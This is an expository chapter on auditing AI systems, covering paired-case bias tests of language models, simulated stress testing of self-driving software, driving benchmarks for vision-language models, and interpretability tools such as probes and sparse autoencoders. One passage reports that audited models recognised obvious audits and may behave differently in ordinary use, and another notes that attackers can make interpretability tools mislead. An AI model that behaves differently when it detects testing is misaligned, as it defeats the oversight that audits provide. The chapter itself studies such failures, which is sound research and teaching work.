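The traits that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 linked most strongly to African Americans were all positive when the researchers asked directly about the group, but all negative when the texts only implied race through dialect. A test that swapped the words "Black" and "White" could therefore have missed the negative associations.

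The models in this study ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all long superseded. Results from later work have been more mixed. *Aligning to What?* (2025) applied the same method to other models and found that they assigned unfavourable traits even when the prompt named the race. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found a stronger bias when a model compared two texts than when it rated each alone.

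Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 comparisons they planned in advance showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. The test could detect bias, because it found artificial differences that the researchers had planted. This need not contradict the triage results of Wang and colleagues, who stated the patient's race outright.

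However, the models nearly always identified obvious audits as audits, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. They also favoured whichever candidate was listed first, and this effect was as large as any effect of the names. In an audit that always listed one group first, it could look like racial bias.

Whether a paired-case test finds bias depends on the cases chosen as well as the cue changed. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested how 11 models prioritised emergency calls in two languages when the description of a person's race, gender or religious appearance changed. Six of the 15 pairs of calls described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation, and showed almost no bias in any model. All the substantial bias appeared in the other nine pairs, which had no clear signs of a threat.

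This makes sense, because a stabbing is urgent whoever is involved, while the description can more easily affect the priority of an ambiguous call. A police force that tested a model only on clear emergencies would probably find no bias. The audit's 19,800 responses come from only 15 pairs of calls, so the results may not hold for other kinds of call.

Writing style is hard to vary without altering the facts. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) describes an audit of decisions on complaints to the US consumer-finance regulator. Two models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest different ages, places, education levels and incomes. The researchers first explored 2,000 complaints, then settled on an analysis and ran it once on 1,000 new ones. This guards against reporting a chance pattern, but a rewrite that dropped a fact could still change the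 decision.

### What a paired-case test misses

A paired test may find no difference because it was too small to detect one. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no significant differences in four open-weight models, but with only six cases it could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. One apparent pattern came from a single name, which is a reason to use several names for each group. The paper recommends that auditors report how much answers vary when the input is unchanged, and the smallest difference their test could reliably detect.

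A larger test would still miss bias that comes through facts correlated with the trait being tested. Suppose a benefits office uses a model that recommends stopping payments to anyone who has missed two appointments. Among disabled claimants, 30% have missed two, perhaps because travelling is hard for them, compared with 10% of other claimants. Adding or removing the word "disabled" never changes the recommendation, so the model passes the paired test, even though it recommends stopping payments to disabled claimants three times as often. In Amazon's hiring tool, the name of an all-women college was a similar proxy for gender.

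Comparing the rates on real records would reveal this gap. A second paired test, which changes only the number of missed appointments, would confirm that the model relies on them. Neither test can settle whether missed appointments are a fair reason to stop someone's payments, which is a question for lawyers and the officials responsible for the benefit.

Some cases have no sensible pair. Rickman left out records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because changing the person's gender would have changed the situation described. In such cases, a person's sex is closely tied to the care they need, and a biased summary could be especially harmful.

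Hofmann and colleagues partly addressed this limit by also testing texts in the two dialects with different meanings. People who speak different dialects often write about different things, so these texts are closer to what a model would process in practice. The results were similar overall. But when texts differ in both dialect and content, either could cause a difference in the model's judgements.

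## Searching for failures of driving systems in simulation

Serious crashes are too rare for a developer to learn how a self-driving car fails just by driving it and waiting. RAND calculated that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the human death rate. In a simulator, the developer can send the same software past a hidden pedestrian thousands of times without hurting anyone, and concentrate on the situations most likely to go wrong.

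In driving, each decision also affects what the model sees next. If a car steers too far left, its camera records a different next image, whereas misreading one X-ray doesn't change the next X-ray. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a model trained to imitate human drivers may then enter situations that were rare in its training data. Its errors can compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. An *open-loop* test can't reveal this because it only checks the path the model plans from recorded images. In a *closed-loop* test, the car follows the model's plan and the simulator produces the next image from the car's new position.

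### Adding fog to the picture

An early approach was *metamorphic testing*, which checks how a program's outputs on related inputs should relate to each other. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that a calculator gives the opposite value for −0.7. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the general form:

p(f(x)) = g(p(x)),

where p is the program, f changes the input and g is the matching change in the output. If f adds fog to a road image, g should leave the steering angle alone. The invariance tests in CheckList work the same way.

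*DeepTest* (2017) applied this idea to three networks from a public contest, which steered a car from camera images. Several angles can be safe on the same stretch of road, so the test allows a tolerance. A network passes on an altered image if

(human angle − network's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where MSE is the network's average squared error on the unaltered images and λ is a number the tester picks. For a network called Rambo, the MSE was about 0.05 on a scale where 1 means 25 degrees. With λ = 5, Rambo could be up to 12.5 degrees away from the human driver's angle before the test counted a failure.

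At that setting, the networks failed on 4,448 foggy images, and Rambo accounted for 4,112 of them. Of the 741 failures in rain, 650 came from another network, Chauffeur. The totals depend heavily on the tolerance, since failures in rain fell from 6,133 at λ = 1 to 63 at λ = 10. But the contrast between Rambo and Chauffeur suggests they had different failure modes.

The researchers made the fog with photo-editing software, and real fog may look different. The networks also controlled only the steering, so the tests could not check whether a system would slow down in fog, as a good driver does.

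### Learning to cause a crash

*Adaptive stress testing* uses a second algorithm that learns to make the car crash. Engineers first used it on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search algorithm controls what would otherwise be left to chance: how each pedestrian accelerates, and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. At each time step:

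1. The algorithm picks the accelerations and measurement errors.
2. The simulator moves the pedestrians and passes the faulty measurements to the driving software, which reacts.
3. The simulator reports whether the car has hit someone and how unusual the chosen disturbances were.
4. The algorithm receives a reward and uses it to improve its later choices.

The reward has three cases:

| Situation | Reward |
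|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian | 0 |
| Time runs out with no crash | −10,000 − 1,000 × distance from car to pedestrian |
| Any other step | −ln(1 + M) |

M measures how far the disturbances are from normal, in units similar to standard deviations. Normal means that the pedestrian keeps walking straight and the sensors make no errors. The large penalty makes almost any crash score better than none, and the distance term rewards near misses, which guides the search towards a crash. The last row gives plausible crashes better scores. If a pedestrian drifts slightly off course for ten steps, with M = 0.5 each time, the penalty is 10 × ln 1.5, or about 4. If the pedestrian lunges at the car for three steps with M = 20, the penalty is 3 × ln 21, or about 9, so the drift scores better.

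The method returns the most likely path it found to a crash, which a developer can replay, but it does not return a crash rate. In two of the three scenes that Koren and colleagues tried, the pedestrian was to blame, so a developer could learn nothing from those crashes about how to improve the car. In the third, the driving software was at fault because it ignored pedestrians until they had stepped off the kerb. The researchers deliberately used simple, unsafe software, so finding a crash was easy.

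*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a harder case, the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the search controls only the error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The paper compares the method with random errors and with a diffusion model, a generator retrained on the most dangerous errors found so far.

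| How the errors were chosen | Runs | Runs ending in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% |

The 94.6% measures how well the algorithm learned to cause crashes, not how often the truck would crash in traffic. Most of these crashes followed a similar pattern, and they required errors that were much less likely than those in the crashes the diffusion model found. The researchers judged four of the diffusion model's nine crashes to be physically unavoidable, because the truck could not brake hard enough to stop in time. They blamed the planner for the other five.

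Warner and colleagues grouped the error sequences by shape to identify failure modes shared by separate crashes, and found three clusters. Errors in the other vehicle's perceived distance ahead mattered more than errors in its sideways position. When they fed a typical sequence from the clusters back into the simulator, it caused crashes again.

These results depend on the researchers' assumptions about sensor errors, which they did not measure. They assumed that the errors follow a bell curve with a spread of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance ahead, as a limit that the truck's sensors ought to meet.

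### Estimating how often a crash would happen

Once developers know that a crash is possible, they will want to know how likely it is. Estimating this by plain simulation is slow, because it takes about 1/(p × ε²) runs to estimate a probability p with a relative error of ε. For a one-in-a-thousand event and a relative error of 1%, that is ten million runs, a figure that *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) also gives.

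*Importance sampling* simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur in traffic, then gives each crash less weight to compensate. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) sets out the estimate for vehicle testing:

crash probability ≈ (1/N) × Σ I(x) × p(x)/q(x).

The sum is over N simulated runs. For a run with conditions x, I(x) is 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it didn't, p(x) is the probability of those conditions in traffic, and q(x) is their probability in the simulation. Conditions that are 500 times as likely in the simulation as in traffic count for one five-hundredth as much, so the estimate is correct on average, but only if every condition that can cause a crash has some chance of appearing in the simulation.

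Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and the car hits the pedestrian in 10% of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash probability is 0.0001. A developer who doesn't know this makes the pedestrian step out in half of 1,000 simulated runs and gets 50 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

(50 × 0.002)/1,000 = 0.0001.

The typical chance error is about 14%. Plain simulation would need some 530,000 runs to do as well.

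The saving depends on guessing correctly which conditions are dangerous. In the example, a run in which nobody steps out has a weight of about 2, so one unexpected crash in such a run would raise the estimate from 0.0001 to 0.0021. The estimate also depends on accurate traffic figures. If pedestrians actually step out in 1 of every 100 encounters, the true probability is ten times higher, and no amount of simulation would reveal the mistake.

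Gains on realistic systems are smaller than in this example. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested a whole driving system, including its deep networks, on a simulated highway. Their method, which adjusts q as it runs, was 2 to 20 times faster than plain simulation. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) instead breaks the rare event into less rare stages. For example, if the car comes within 5 metres of an obstacle in 10% of runs, within 1 metre in 10% of those, and crashes in 1% of those, the crash probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

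### A map of failures with a hidden pedestrian

Some recent driving systems are *vision-language-action models*, which plan a car's path from camera images and text, such as a navigation command. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, along with LAW, a planner that doesn't use language. They rebuilt street scenes in 3D from recorded drives and added a parked vehicle and a pedestrian walking out from behind it. Each scene had a control with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian, since a car that brakes in both hasn't responded to the pedestrian.

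The researchers set the difficulty by the time to collision, d, at the moment the pedestrian becomes visible. A car at 4 metres per second is then 4d metres away. It covers 2 metres during a half-second reaction delay and should stop 1 metre short, which leaves 4d − 3 metres for braking. The deceleration it needs is

4² / (2 × (4d − 3)) = 8/(4d − 3) metres per second squared.

This is a gentle 1.6 at d = 2 seconds and a hard 5.7 at d = 1.1 seconds.

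Their *failure map* divides this range into four levels of difficulty and records the share of scenes at each level in which the model's planned path hits the pedestrian. The map is then used to allocate new scenes for the next round of training in proportion to the failure rates. If the rates were 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, the levels would get 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the new scenes. The table shows open-loop results on separate test scenes before and after five rounds.

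| Measure | AutoVLA | ReCogDrive | LAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path avoids the pedestrian | 26% → 58% | 39% → 77% | 97% → 79% |
| Slows before reaching the parked vehicle | 10% → 58% | 30% → 63% | 100% → 87% |
| Brakes in response to the pedestrian | 9% → 12% | 5% → 19% | 4% → 55% |
| Brakes needlessly in the control scene | 0% → 1% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 1% |

AutoVLA and ReCogDrive learned to slow down before a parked vehicle that might hide a pedestrian, but they still rarely braked when one appeared. The test put every model at the same position and speed when the pedestrian came into view, so the earlier slowing doesn't explain why they rarely braked. However, the braking measure uses only the first image that shows the pedestrian, so it could miss a reaction that starts a moment later.

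The control scenes matter because a system can avoid pedestrians by hardly moving, which is how LAW got the best score for avoiding them before the extra training. ReCogDrive developed the same fault when the researchers left the control scenes out of its training. Its score for avoiding pedestrians rose from 75% to 94%, but its progress in the control scenes fell from 67% to 22% of what an expert program achieved.

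*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) also found that neither AutoVLA nor another model, Alpamayo-1.5, responded to hazards. A few images were enough to show that lighting affected the planned paths more than a pedestrian did, but judging whether a model handles hazards took hundreds of images in which the car needed to react.

A car can detect a danger and still brake too weakly. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner called DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user before 95.9% of its simulated collisions, so more training in spotting vehicles would probably have prevented few of them.

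### Driving questions without a view of the road

Developers also use vision-language models to answer questions about a road scene and explain driving decisions. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built the DriveBench benchmark in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* to test whether the answers depend on the images. They gave 12 models clear images, images with 15 kinds of damage such as fog or a failed camera, and completely black images. The table shows accuracy on three-option questions about how an object is moving.

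| Model | Clear image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion weights) | 60.0% | 23.5% |

People scored 93.3% with clear images. GPT-4o did just as well without images as with them, and much better than the 33% expected from guessing. Xie and colleagues think models can infer an answer from the question, which includes the object's position in the picture and which camera took it. LLaVA-NeXT and the larger Qwen2-VL did lose accuracy without images.

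On another set of questions, about what the car itself would do next, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with images and 24.0% without. These questions had four options, so the model was guessing either way, and the similar scores are not evidence of the same fault. On open questions about planning, an AI grader gave GPT-4o 76 points out of 100 with clear images and 73 with black ones. Advice such as "keep a safe distance" suits almost any road, so these similar scores point to a problem with the grading as much as with the model.

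The models could sometimes recognise a bad image when the question drew attention to it. When the question mentioned the damage, models more often replied that they could not tell, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage.

In *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), three stronger models scored 11 to 17 percentage points lower without the image but only 1 to 4 points lower with a damaged one. This suggests that they used the overall scene and few of its details. Damage may also leave the important part of an image intact, so *Hidden Hazards* (2026) controls where the damage falls relative to the hazard.

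In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six small open vision-language models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. In the bad-weather part of the test, PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7%. PaliGemma was about equally accurate whether the right answer was yes or no, but SmolVLM got 86% right when the answer was no and 44% when the answer was yes. A car that relied on SmolVLM would miss many real hazards, and the overall score would not show this. The six models also gave confident answers without an image.

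None of these tests involves driving, and most of the models are old or small. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four recent models by having them drive a real Toyota Corolla slowly around cones in a car park. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past halfway. Astra must have used the camera images, since it is very unlikely to have finished by guesswork, but the result doesn't show how it would respond if the camera failed.

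### From the simulator to the road

Luo and colleagues also tested three versions of ReCogDrive in a real van on a closed track, pulling a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked vehicle.

| Version of ReCogDrive | Safe passages in closed-loop simulation | Safe passages on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 1 of 5 |
| After open-loop training | 43% | 4 of 5 |
| After further closed-loop training | 86% | 2 of 5 |

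Training helped both in simulation and on the track, but the version that did best in simulation came second on the track. This could easily be luck, because with five trials each, two equally good versions would split at least as unevenly as 4 to 2 about half the time. But the open-loop version also did better on images recorded from the van, where its planned paths avoided the dummy in 99% of checks, compared with 65% for the closed-loop version.

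The researchers suggest that the closed-loop simulator was partly responsible. It carried out only the first half-second of each plan before replacing it with a new one, so training in it may have done little to improve the rest of the plan. On the van, the model took about 0.8 seconds to produce a plan, and the later part may have mattered more.

Open-loop tests can also mislead. Open-loop training doubled AutoVLA's open-loop score for avoiding pedestrians, but its collision rate in closed-loop simulation rose from 36% to 75%. Closed-loop training then cut the rate to 12%.

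A simulator can be good enough to find failures even if it does not accurately show how often they happen or which model is safer. A crash found in simulation shows that at least one sequence of events makes the software crash, however many other runs go well. Whether the crash could happen on a road depends on what caused it. Software that ignores pedestrians on the kerb will do so on a real road too, whereas a network that fails in artificial fog might cope with real fog. Luo and colleagues guarded against unrealistic images by discarding training scenes in which a standard detector could not recognise the added pedestrian as a person.

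A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence than one that finds some, because the search itself may be at fault. Warner and colleagues tried four learning rates for their search algorithm. With two of them, 96% of the runs ended in a crash, compared with only 3% for the other two. A search can also find only failures caused by things it controls, so theirs could not have found a crash caused by glare or a missing lane marking.

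The 2,000 random runs produced no crashes, so by the 3/n rule, the truck crashes in at most 0.15% of such cut-ins if real sensor errors resemble the simulated ones.

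## Looking inside the model

In simulated street scenes, AutoVLA rarely braked when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. Its planned paths do not show whether it failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them and kept driving. To find out, a researcher has to examine the model's internal values, the numbers that each layer computes from an image and passes to the next.

Some evidence from inside a model is only correlational. A researcher may find that an internal value is usually high when the model makes a mistake, but that value might rise whenever an image is difficult. The researcher can get stronger evidence from an intervention, which means changing only that value and checking whether the mistake disappears.

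Internal values also come without labels. If a researcher names one "chest drain", somebody has to check that it responds specifically to chest drains and not to every thin bright line. A radiologist is better able to do that than a programmer.

### Attribution maps

The simplest attribution map shows the gradient for each pixel, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This map can miss features that determined the output. Suppose a model's score rises from 0 to 1 as the brightness of a metal marker on an X-ray rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 if the marker gets any brighter. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the marker produced the whole score.

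*Integrated gradients* solves this by fading the image in from a blank one and averaging the gradient along the way. Write F for the model's output, x for the X-ray and b for the blank image. The attribution of pixel i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (the full X-ray). In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. The marker's attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full score. The attributions of all the pixels always add up to the difference between the output for the X-ray and the output for the blank image.

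*Grad-CAM* scores regions instead of pixels. The later layers of many image networks produce a stack of small grids, and each grid has high values wherever some visual pattern appears. Grad-CAM gives each grid Aₖ a weight wₖ, the average gradient of the output with respect to the grid's cells, and adds the grids together:

map = max(0, Σ wₖAₖ).

The grids often have only 7 × 7 cells, so the map can highlight a corner of an X-ray but can't single out a letter printed there.

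*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) includes a study of COVID-19 detectors that DeGrave published with Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee in 2021. Other groups had reported very accurate detectors, often trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. The three researchers trained some networks on data of this kind and others on a dataset in which the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain. They then tested each network on the other dataset.

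| Training data | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Positives from publications and websites, negatives from a US hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Positives and negatives from one Spanish region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the second lost about 60%.

The drop could have more than one cause. For instance, X-rays in publications may show unusually obvious disease, which would make the Spanish cases harder to classify. The researchers checked this by counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, and the gap remained.

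The maps suggested a more specific explanation. The researchers made them with a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many starting images instead of using one blank one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. These features differed between the sources for reasons unrelated to disease, which would explain the poor results on the external test. The maps showed where to look, but the external test was needed to show how much the letters mattered.

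The researchers then swapped the side markers between a negative X-ray and a positive one, and the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to even. At most a handful of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Repeating the test on a random sample of X-rays confirmed the result. The swap is much better evidence than the maps, which only show the calculated effect of tiny changes to pixels.

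When the researchers cropped the markers out of the images and retrained the network, it did no better on the other dataset, probably because it switched to other shortcuts. They got better results by training a network on positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals and period. It scored 0.80 on the first dataset, compared with 0.70 for the original Spanish network, even though it had about a twentieth as many training images.

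A patient's sex is a possible shortcut that the external test could not have revealed, because men were more likely to be positive in both datasets. This shortcut is also hard to see on a map, because sex affects the whole X-ray.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, studied two other cues that have no location, the contrast and sharpness of the whole image. They took X-rays of patients with no abnormal findings, made half of them sharper or blurrier, and trained a network to tell the two halves apart. On COVIDx, a public collection, this network separated COVID-19 patients from the others with an AUC of 0.84, although it had learned nothing about the disease. A detector trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on images from that collection and 0.57 to 0.61 on three others. A map of such a detector might well highlight the lungs.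 This could wrongly reassure a radiologist, who can check what lies in the highlighted region but not which property of it the network used.

Looking at only a few maps can also give false reassurance. The developers of COVID-Net, one of the published detectors, examined three images and reported no shortcut. When DeGrave and his co-authors trained a network of the same design, it lost much of its accuracy on outside data. According to CLP, a magazine for clinical laboratories, several hospitals had deployed COVID-Net, though it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

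### Concept directions

Some cues are easier to name than to outline on an image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that pixel scores do not let us ask whether an abstract concept mattered to a prediction. *Testing with concept activation vectors*, which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced, starts from a concept that a person has chosen. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version of the procedure. To find out whether chest drains affect a model's diagnosis of collapsed lungs, a researcher would:

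1. Collect some X-rays with drains and some without.
2. Run them through the model and record the internal values at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction in which its score for "drain" rises fastest is the concept vector, v.
4. Take the X-rays that the model labels "collapsed lung" and calculate, for each one, how much the output would rise if the layer's values moved slightly in the direction v.
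5. Average the results and test whether they differ significantly from those for random sets of images.

The quantity in the fourth step is

S(x) = g(x) · v,

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's values. Suppose a layer has only two values, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (2, 1). Then S = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so moving the values by 0.1 towards "drain" would raise the output by about 0.2.

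*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found a similar shortcut in a large multimodal model. The researchers asked the model to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, then ranked the concepts it used. One of the top concepts was named "wiring". The X-rays that activated it most showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already suspected or was treating an illness. A radiologist can check whether the name fits in a minute by looking at those X-rays. Erasing the wires from the images would test whether they affected the model's answers.

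Names are easiest to check when a person picks the example images, because the person chooses the name before the direction is computed. But the direction can still pick up something else that the examples share. Patients with chest drains are often sicker than others, so a vector for "drain" may partly represent severe illness. The gradient then measures the combined effect of the drain and the illness. DeGrave considered using concept vectors in his own audits but decided against it, partly because the method assumes that each concept corresponds to a single direction inside the network. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* also shows that an attacker can deliberately make such tools give misleading results, such as that corgis are important for classifying honeycombs.

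### Probes and two ways to miss a blinker

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) uses probes, which are linear classifiers, to examine why small models fail at simple questions about traffic.

The researchers tested five models, one of them in two versions, all small enough that they might run on a car's own computer. In each model, a vision component processes the image, a connecting component translates the result, and a language model produces the answer. A wrong answer could come from any of these parts.

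The researchers used a driving simulator to make sets of images that were the same except for one detail, such as which of a truck's blinkers was on. They recorded the internal values at every layer and trained probes to tell the images apart. A probe computes

z = W × (f − μ)/σ + b,

where f is the list of internal values, μ and σ are their averages and standard deviations over the training images, and W and b are what the probe learns. For a question with two answers, z is a single number, and its sign gives the probe's answer. Because the images differ in only one detail, the probe can't succeed by picking up something else about the scene.

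The table compares the models' own answers with those of probes on the last layer, for test images in which the truck or pedestrian was 5 metres away. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Which blinker is on? Probe | Which way is the pedestrian walking? Model | Which way is the pedestrian walking? Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 53% | 63% |
| DriveFusionQA | 50% | 89% | 50% | 67% |
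| Ovis2.5 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 65% |

InternVL3.5 did no better than chance on the blinkers, but its last layer contained the answer almost every time. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a *cognitive failure*, in which the information is present but the model does not turn it into the right word. Both the models and the probes did badly on the pedestrian's direction. This is a *perceptual failure*, in which the information does not reach the last layer in a usable form.

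A developer needs to know which failure has occurred, even though a passenger would not notice the difference. A better vision component would probably not help InternVL3.5 with a nearby blinker, because the information already reaches the last layer. The researchers suggest changing how training connects visual information to words. In some cognitive failures, they found that the model had split its probability among several forms of the right answer, such as "two" and "tw", which could leave a wrong answer with the highest probability.

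The suggested repair for a perceptual failure, improving the vision component, may not always be the right one. In Ovis2.5, probes in the middle of the vision component could partly read the pedestrian's direction at 5 metres, but accuracy fell in later layers. The model had captured some of the information and then lost it. A developer therefore needs probes at several layers, because a probe at the last layer shows only that the information is missing by the end.

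A model can also fail at the same question for different reasons. At 20 metres or more, the vision components retained too little information about the blinkers for the language models to recover the answer. InternVL3.5 would therefore need different repairs for nearby and distant trucks.

A linear probe can miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly. This limitation matters less at the last layer, where the model itself applies only a linear step to choose its next word. Even when a probe finds information, the model may not use it.

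The researchers tested this by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the internal values while the model describes an image. When they steered away from "pedestrian present", the pedestrian disappeared from at least 94% of the descriptions that had mentioned one, and the rest of the description stayed accurate. Steering also switched the blinker in 77% to 100% of descriptions, depending on the model. But in DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving, steering changed the number of pedestrians in only three of 38 descriptions.

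Steering is an intervention, so it gives better evidence than a probe's accuracy. But the researchers tried five strengths on each image and counted the image as a success if any strength worked. Strong enough steering may also change the output through a direction the model hardly uses in normal operation. The names are easy to check because they are the labels of the training images, and anyone can see whether a truck's left blinker is on.

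### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of features, which people or other models name afterwards. It is useful because a single internal value in a layer may rise for several unrelated reasons. This happens because a layer can represent more concepts than it has values by giving the concepts overlapping patterns of values.

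Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, applied a basic version to a chest X-ray model. The autoencoder first turns the internal values x into a longer list of features z, then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = max(0, W₁(x − c) + b)

x̂ = W₂z + c.

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|zⱼ|.

The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises large feature values, which pushes most features to exactly zero. λ sets the balance between the two. In this case, the autoencoder turned 512 internal values into 8,192 features, of which about 16 were active for a typical X-ray.

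The researchers gave MedGemma the X-rays that activated each feature most and asked it to name what they had in common. They then tested whether MedGemma could use the name to pick out other X-rays that activated the feature. Its accuracy was at least 70% for 21 features, where guessing would give 50%. It reached that level for only two of the original internal values.

One of the 21 feature names describes a severe collapsed lung with "multiple lines/tubes in place". A model that relied on such a feature might be detecting the collapsed lung, the tubes or both. A radiologist could investigate which by comparing X-rays that show only one of the two. Renzulli and colleagues say that medical experts still need to check the features.

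Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, worked on a larger scale, with 909,873 CT and MRI images. They report that ten features recovered up to 87.8% of a model's performance at recognising anatomy. This percentage makes the result look better than it is, because guessing scores an AUC of 0.5, which is already 55% of the full model's 0.907. The ten features scored about 0.80, so they kept about 73% of the model's advantage over guessing.

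That is still a lot for ten features out of thousands, but the scans showed normal anatomy, so the result does not show that a few features can capture a disease. AI also named the features and checked the names. Given five descriptions, MedGemma picked the right one for 70 of 100 features from one model and 83 of 100 from another. The researchers had chosen the 100 features that scored best for representing a single concept, and the wrong descriptions came from other features, so MedGemma could often pick the right description even if it was only roughly accurate.

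Features can also flag likely errors. In *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026), patterns of features distinguished real detections of prostate and pancreatic cancer from false ones. A hospital could use such patterns to decide which scans a radiologist should check first. But according to the paper, the patterns show which features occur together with errors, not which ones cause them.

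### A feature behind changed answers

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, went further by removing a feature and observing the effect. They studied models that change their answer when someone rewords a question about the same X-ray. For example, a model might answer "No" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Yes" to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?", although the questions mean the same thing.

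They collected 158 such flips by MedGemma 4B and used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features active for the two wordings. Feature 3818, in the middle of the model, was repeatedly among the features that changed most. Its value was 302 to 386 for questions like "Is there evidence of X?" and 0 to 50 for questions like "Can you see X?". They concluded that the feature responds to formal language and that a high value makes the model less likely to answer "Yes".

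To test whether the feature caused the flips, they subtracted its contribution from the internal values for the reworded question:

new values = old values − Δf × d.

Here Δf is how much the feature changed between the two wordings, and d is the direction that the autoencoder associates with the feature. They measured the effect on the margin, which is the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". Removing the feature undid 44.8% of the change in the margin on average, but it fully reversed only 23 of the 158 flips. For example, if rewording moves the margin from +1 to −1, undoing 44.8% of the change brings it back to about −0.1, so the answer is still "No".

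The researchers then tried two remedies on a larger set of questions.

| Change | Questions with a flip | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Set feature 3818 to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Rewrite every question in one fixed form | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Setting a random feature to zero had no effect, so the experiment is good evidence that feature 3818 contributes to the flips. It is not the only cause, because setting any of four other features to zero also reduced them. Rewriting the questions reduced the flips by two-thirds as much as changing the feature did, and a hospital could do it without access to the model's internal values.

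The name "formal language" is less certain than the feature's effect. To rule out that the feature responds to particular words, the researchers showed that "Any evidence of X here?" gave a low value of 68 even though it contains "evidence". But all the example questions with high values begin with "Is", and none of those with low values do, so the feature might respond to that pattern instead. Someone without medical training could test this with a few new questions, such as a casual one that begins with "Is".

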